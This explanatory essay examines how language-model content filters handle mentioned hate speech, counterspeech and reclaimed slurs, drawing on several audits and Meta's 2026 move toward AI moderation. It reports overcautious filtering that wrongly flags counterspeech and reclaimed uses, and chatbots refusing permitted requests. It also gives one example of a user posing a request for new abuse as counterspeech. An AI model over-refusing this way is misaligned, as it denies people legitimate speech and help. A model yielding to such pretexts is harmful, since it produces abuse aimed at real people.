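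Gligorić and her coauthors designed the fix after studying GPT-4's errors on counterspeech, and evaluated it on counterspeech too. Testing it on rebuttals that don't condemn anything, or on neutral reports of hate speech, would also help show whether it works more widely. They did not try fine-tuning (training a model further on many examples), which they acknowledge might reduce errors more. There is also no human error rate to compare with GPT-4's 1.55%.

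### Instructions or examples

Platforms have to choose between explaining their rules to a model and showing it past decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 4,000 posts they labelled by hand from the social network Bluesky. In the instruction condition, models received some or all of Bluesky's policy: short definitions of each kind of harm, the reasons behind the rules, and detailed rules with exceptions. In the example condition, models received short definitions, about ten past posts for each kind of harm, and ten safe posts.

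Instructions and examples worked about equally well for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, its F1 score was 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with the best set of examples. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged posts that are harmful. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful.

Detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This resembles the effect of the 2024 instruction, but it doesn't prove that the models understood the policy better. When harmful posts are rare, raising the threshold for flagging can increase F1 by itself. Suppose 2.7% of posts are hateful and a filter has GPT-4's original rates on hate speech, catching 80.00% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 8.89% of the rest. Its F1 is about 0.32. Raising its threshold until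 the false positive rate falls to 1.55% brings F1 to about 0.50, although the filter is no better at recognising hate and now misses almost half of it.

With examples, two of the models flagged more posts, both harmful and harmless, than they did with the full policy. The true positive rate rose from 58% to 88% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and from 67% to 92% for Gemma 4, an open Google model. In the 2024 study, by contrast, examples made GPT-4 flag less. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Gligorić and colleagues picked rebuttals that a filter might mistake for hate, while most of the examples in the Bluesky study were posts that the platform had moderated.

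Examples also made Gemma 4 about 6.5 times slower and roughly tripled the cost of labelling with the commercial models, largely because every request included dozens of posts, many with images. The five sentences in the 2024 prompt would cost far less.

An instruction about counterspeech is an exception to a general rule, and different models may give exceptions different weight. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to cite the parts of the policy behind their decisions. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions. Each model left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. A sentence about quoting hate speech could have less effect in a policy that long than it had in the short 2024 prompt.

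Specialised safety models were harder to instruct. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to apply its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts and 0.24 when given Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts. The study did not test counterspeech separately, and the annotators and models judged each post without the surrounding conversation. Its results therefore don't show how these models would treat a reply whose target is visible only in the thread.

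## When a filter should let harmful words through

Teaching a filter to recognise mention is useful only if mentions are what a platform should allow. Gligorić and colleagues argue that developers should decide how filters treat mentioned language and write the rule down:

1. Every filter already allows some mentions of harmful language and blocks others, even if nobody has stated the rule.
2. Counterspeech is permissible by definition, because it opposes harmful speech.
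3. Developers should therefore state explicitly how a filter is to treat mentioned language.

A filter must label a post that quotes abuse, and if nobody has decided what the label should be, the label will depend on the training data. Gligorić and coauthors cite a typical question for the people who label such data: "Does the above text contain rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful, or unreasonable language?" A rebuttal that quotes an insult contains one, so an annotator could fairly answer yes. A filter trained on many such answers will tend to flag posts that quote abuse, although nobody chose that policy.

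The claim that counterspeech is always permissible is weaker, because a reply can oppose racism and also threaten the racist. TikTok's policy, which the study cites as recognising the value of counterspeech, exempts only "non-harassing counter speech". If counterspeech is harmless by definition, as it is for TikTok, then it is always permissible. But a filter would then have to determine whether a reply is harmless before classifying it as counterspeech, so the definition would not help it decide whether to allow the reply.

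The argument also generalizes from counterspeech to all mentioned language. Court reports and personal testimony mention slurs without opposing anyone, so a premise about counterspeech gives no reason to allow them.

### Harmless uses and harmful mentions

A post that uses harmful language may or may not do harm, and the same is true of a post that mentions it. Two of the examples below come from the 2024 paper, and the two with blanks are invented.

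| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Used** | "Jews are born greedy", posted as an opinion | "Happy Pride, you gorgeous ___s", from a gay man to his friends |
| **Mentioned** | "My grandfather would have called you a ___", sent to a stranger | "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" |

In the Pride message, the writer uses a reclaimed slur to express solidarity. The message about the grandfather attributes the slur to someone else, so it is a mention, but its purpose is to insult the recipient.

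The second writer could reasonably be described as using the slur and only pretending to quote it, since a writer can use and mention a word at once. That description would preserve the principle that mention is harmless. But a filter would have to detect the insult before it could classify the message as a use, so the distinction between use and mention would not help it detect the insult.

Gratuitous repetition is a less clear case. A historian might spell out a racial slur in every sentence of a long thread when "the n-word" would have been enough. Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether such mentions are acceptable, especially when an inoffensive alternative exists.

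Taken literally, the rule in the 2024 prompt fix gives the right answer for both statements about Jews and the wrong answer for the message about the grandfather. It could also lead a model to flag the Pride message. The study could not have revealed these errors because it treated every use as harmful and every mention as harmless.

### What the authors concede

In their ethics statement, Gligorić and colleagues accept that counterspeech "might not be universally beneficial". They cite research on Birdwatch, Twitter's crowdsourced fact-checking programme, which found that participants were more likely to challenge posts from people they disagreed with politically. People can therefore use counterspeech to harass opponents, and the researchers acknowledge that their fix might let harmful content spread in the form of counterspeech.

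Correcting only political opponents is not harassment in itself, since the corrections may all be right. It becomes harassment when the replies are abusive or when hundreds of them reach one person. A filter that checks one post at a time could catch abusive replies but would miss that hundreds were sent to the same person.

They also concede that people can mention words to hide what they mean. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes a similar problem in its October 2026 submission, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. It says that humour and disclaimers make hateful posts look benign. If a rule exempted quotation, people who write such posts could use quotation as another disclaimer.

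Finally, they concede that a word may be acceptable from one speaker and not from another. The text of a post often doesn't reveal who wrote it. A platform could give the filter information about the author, but it would first have to collect or guess people's ethnicity and sexuality.

These concessions rule out defining counterspeech as permissible, but they leave a presumption that a post opposing hatred should stay up unless something else is wrong with it. That presumption is enough to support a written rule, and harmful mentions arguably make one more necessary. Somebody has to decide which mentions to allow, and users can see and challenge a decision only if it is in writing.

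A better rule than the one in the 2024 prompt might be that quoting or reporting hateful language doesn't make a post hateful unless the writer endorses the language or aims it at someone. This would protect a neutral court report but not the message about the grandfather. It wouldn't settle how to treat reclaimed slurs, which writers use rather than merely report.

### Written rules and reclaimed slurs

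Chance and Chang tested whether language models can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones, and whether definitions in the prompt help. They used 300 English social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They tested Perspective API and eight language models, all from around 2024. Four were general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four were moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and the Allen Institute's WildGuard).

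They measured agreement with the majority of annotators by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses. A model that labelled half the posts "reclaimed" at random would agree with the annotators on about 50% of them. A model that labelled half the posts "reclaimed" would have to agree on 65% to reach a kappa of 0.30.

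For the three slurs combined, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was best for the b-word and worst for the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero (0.04). A system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with definitions in the prompt.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, while the basic prompt did not tell the models to do so. It is reasonable to judge a slur more harshly without knowing who wrote it.

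The labels also fit mentions poorly. Annotators could choose between two kinds of reclamation and "neither", which Chance and Chang treated as derogatory. But their list of contexts for the slurs includes quotation, counterspeech and discussion of the slur itself. Someone who quotes a slur to condemn it is not reclaiming it, so the correct answer under this scheme could be "derogatory", and a model that recognised the mention would have had no suitable label to give.

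### What definitions changed

Chance and Chang then gave the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 here measures how well a system finds reclaimed uses, not harmful posts. With the definitions, it rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

The new prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, so some of the improvement may have come from this assumption and not from the definitions. The result for Omni-Moderation is also doubtful because the authors describe Omni-Moderation as a system that returns probability scores, but report labels and written reasons from it.

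ShieldGemma accepts a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. When the authors added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute this to the system becoming less likely to flag both kinds of use, since the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger fall for reclaimed uses might mean the system learned a little about the distinction, but the averages alone can't show that. The higher F1 can't show it either, because a system that labelled all 300 posts "reclaimed" would score about 0.74.

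The definitions affected how the models explained their answers. Words from the definition of reclaimed use became common in the models' reasons for calling a slur derogatory as well as in their reasons for calling it reclaimed. A similar problem could affect the 2024 prompt fix, which has the model write whether a text uses or mentions hateful language before it answers. A model could learn to write "mentions" in the right places without relying on the distinction when it answers.

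LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard could not be steered by prompt in this audit. In the Bluesky study, the later Llama Guard 4 did improve when researchers supplied a policy, but it still performed badly. LlamaGuard 3 has a written policy that defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang point out that reclaimed slurs do not fit this definition, yet the system often flagged them as hate. So developers who write a good rule still have to test whether the filter follows it.

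WildGuard labelled every reclaimed use a harmful request. Its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots and the chatbots' responses, but Chance and Chang tested it on ordinary posts. They acknowledge that the test provides little evidence of how well WildGuard does its intended job. The result still matters to any platform that might adopt WildGuard as a general filter for hate speech.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions in a prompt can't give a model the judgement that reclaimed language requires. They recommend that human reviewers handle such cases and that the affected communities help write the policy. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they tried only one set of definitions on models that are now about two years old. They did find that adding definitions can make a filter worse, so a platform should test each new rule on the model that will apply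 it.

### How commercial services handle counterspeech

Many websites use a technology company's moderation service instead of building their own. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation, Microsoft Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API.

One experiment changed only the group named in a sentence. Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 for toxicity and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service. "Gay" raised them by 0.24 on average, and the broader label "LGBTQ+" by 0.05. Because the rest of the sentence stayed the same, this experiment is better evidence that identity terms cause errors than the 2024 paper's comparison of different replies.

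In another experiment, the researchers examined why the services made mistakes, using SHAP, a method that hides words in a text to estimate how much each contributes to the score. Two of the researchers then read 928 harmless posts that the services had flagged and sorted them by the apparent cause of the error. This was a difficult judgement, and on a sample that both had sorted independently, their kappa was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

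Counterspeech made up between 6% and 9% of the errors, depending on the service. The category covers posts that denounce hate by quoting it or referring directly to it, so it closely matches the kind of mention in the 2024 study. These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how much of the counterspeech each service flagged. A service with 9% of its errors in this category might have flagged nearly all the counterspeech it received or very little, depending on how much there was. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services over-moderate counterspeech, but the error analysis alone shows only that they wrongly flag some of it.

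Errors on other kinds of posts were often more common than errors on counterspeech. Descriptive posts, which discuss hateful subjects without endorsing them, accounted for 9% to 35% of errors, and neutral statements that name a group accounted for 6% to 27%. Some descriptive posts presumably report what others have said, so a rule that protects only counterspeech would still let a filter wrongly flag many mentions.

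The categories also overlap. A rebuttal of an antisemitic claim will usually contain the word "Jews", and a service might flag it for that word rather than for the claim it repeats. To decide what caused an error, the researchers looked at which words SHAP had highlighted, but SHAP can't show whether a service would have recognised the quotation without the identity term.

### Moderation in 2026

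Perspective API will close at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will not help customers move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021 and that its users included the New York Times. Researchers have also relied on it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what its closure means for them.

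Perspective gives a comment scores for fixed attributes such as "toxicity" and "insult". A website can choose the score at which it acts, but it can't instruct the service to treat quotations differently. It can give that instruction to a language model that accepts a written policy, so how to treat quotations is a more practical question now than it was in 2024.

The largest change is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that by June, the company said AI was doing half of its content review. The News International's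 *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wants to raise that share to more than 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

Fewer human reviewers would make false positives more serious. A filter's mistake may only delay a counterspeaker's reply if a person checks each flagged post, but it removes the reply if the system acts alone. Meta says that people will still make the most critical decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, but removing a single reply seems unlikely to count as one of them.

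Meta's early results are encouraging, but its announcement includes no figures for hate speech or counterspeech. Meta reports that the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Meta also claims that the systems can adapt to slang, coded words and niche subcultures, which would help with reclaimed slurs if true.

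The Oversight Board, an independent body that makes binding decisions on individual posts on Meta's platforms, responded within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals. They were also concerned about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms", and asked Meta to publish its test results and audit the systems regularly. The Board has since sought outside views on language models in moderation, and CyberWell made a submission. Published tests would be especially useful if they reported a separate error rate for counterspeech, which is too small a share of posts to affect an overall score much.

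### Filters around chatbots

Chatbots also have filters, and people have ordinary reasons to show a chatbot abusive text. Someone might paste in a threatening message and ask for a translation, or ask whether a comment about their religion is antisemitic. Gligorić and colleagues say the use-mention distinction might matter in human-AI interaction, but they tested only classifiers of posts and replies. The error rates they report therefore do not estimate how often a chatbot would wrongly refuse such requests.

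The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) measured how often chatbots refused to write flyers and poems criticising governments, and found that refusal rates differed between jurisdictions. Those requests were for new criticism, so the results don't establish how often chatbots refuse to translate words that somebody else has already written.

The case for allowing mention is in one respect stronger for chatbots than for social media. Someone who asks for a translation of a threat already has the threat, and only they see the answer, so the abuse doesn't reach a new audience. But users can also use mention as a cover. Someone who asks, "Write the cruellest message a racist could send my neighbour, so that I can rebut it" says they want a counternarrative, but they are asking the chatbot to write new abuse. A rule for chatbots would need to distinguish between handling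 abuse that the user supplies and composing more of it, which the 2024 instruction about quoting and paraphrasing does not do.
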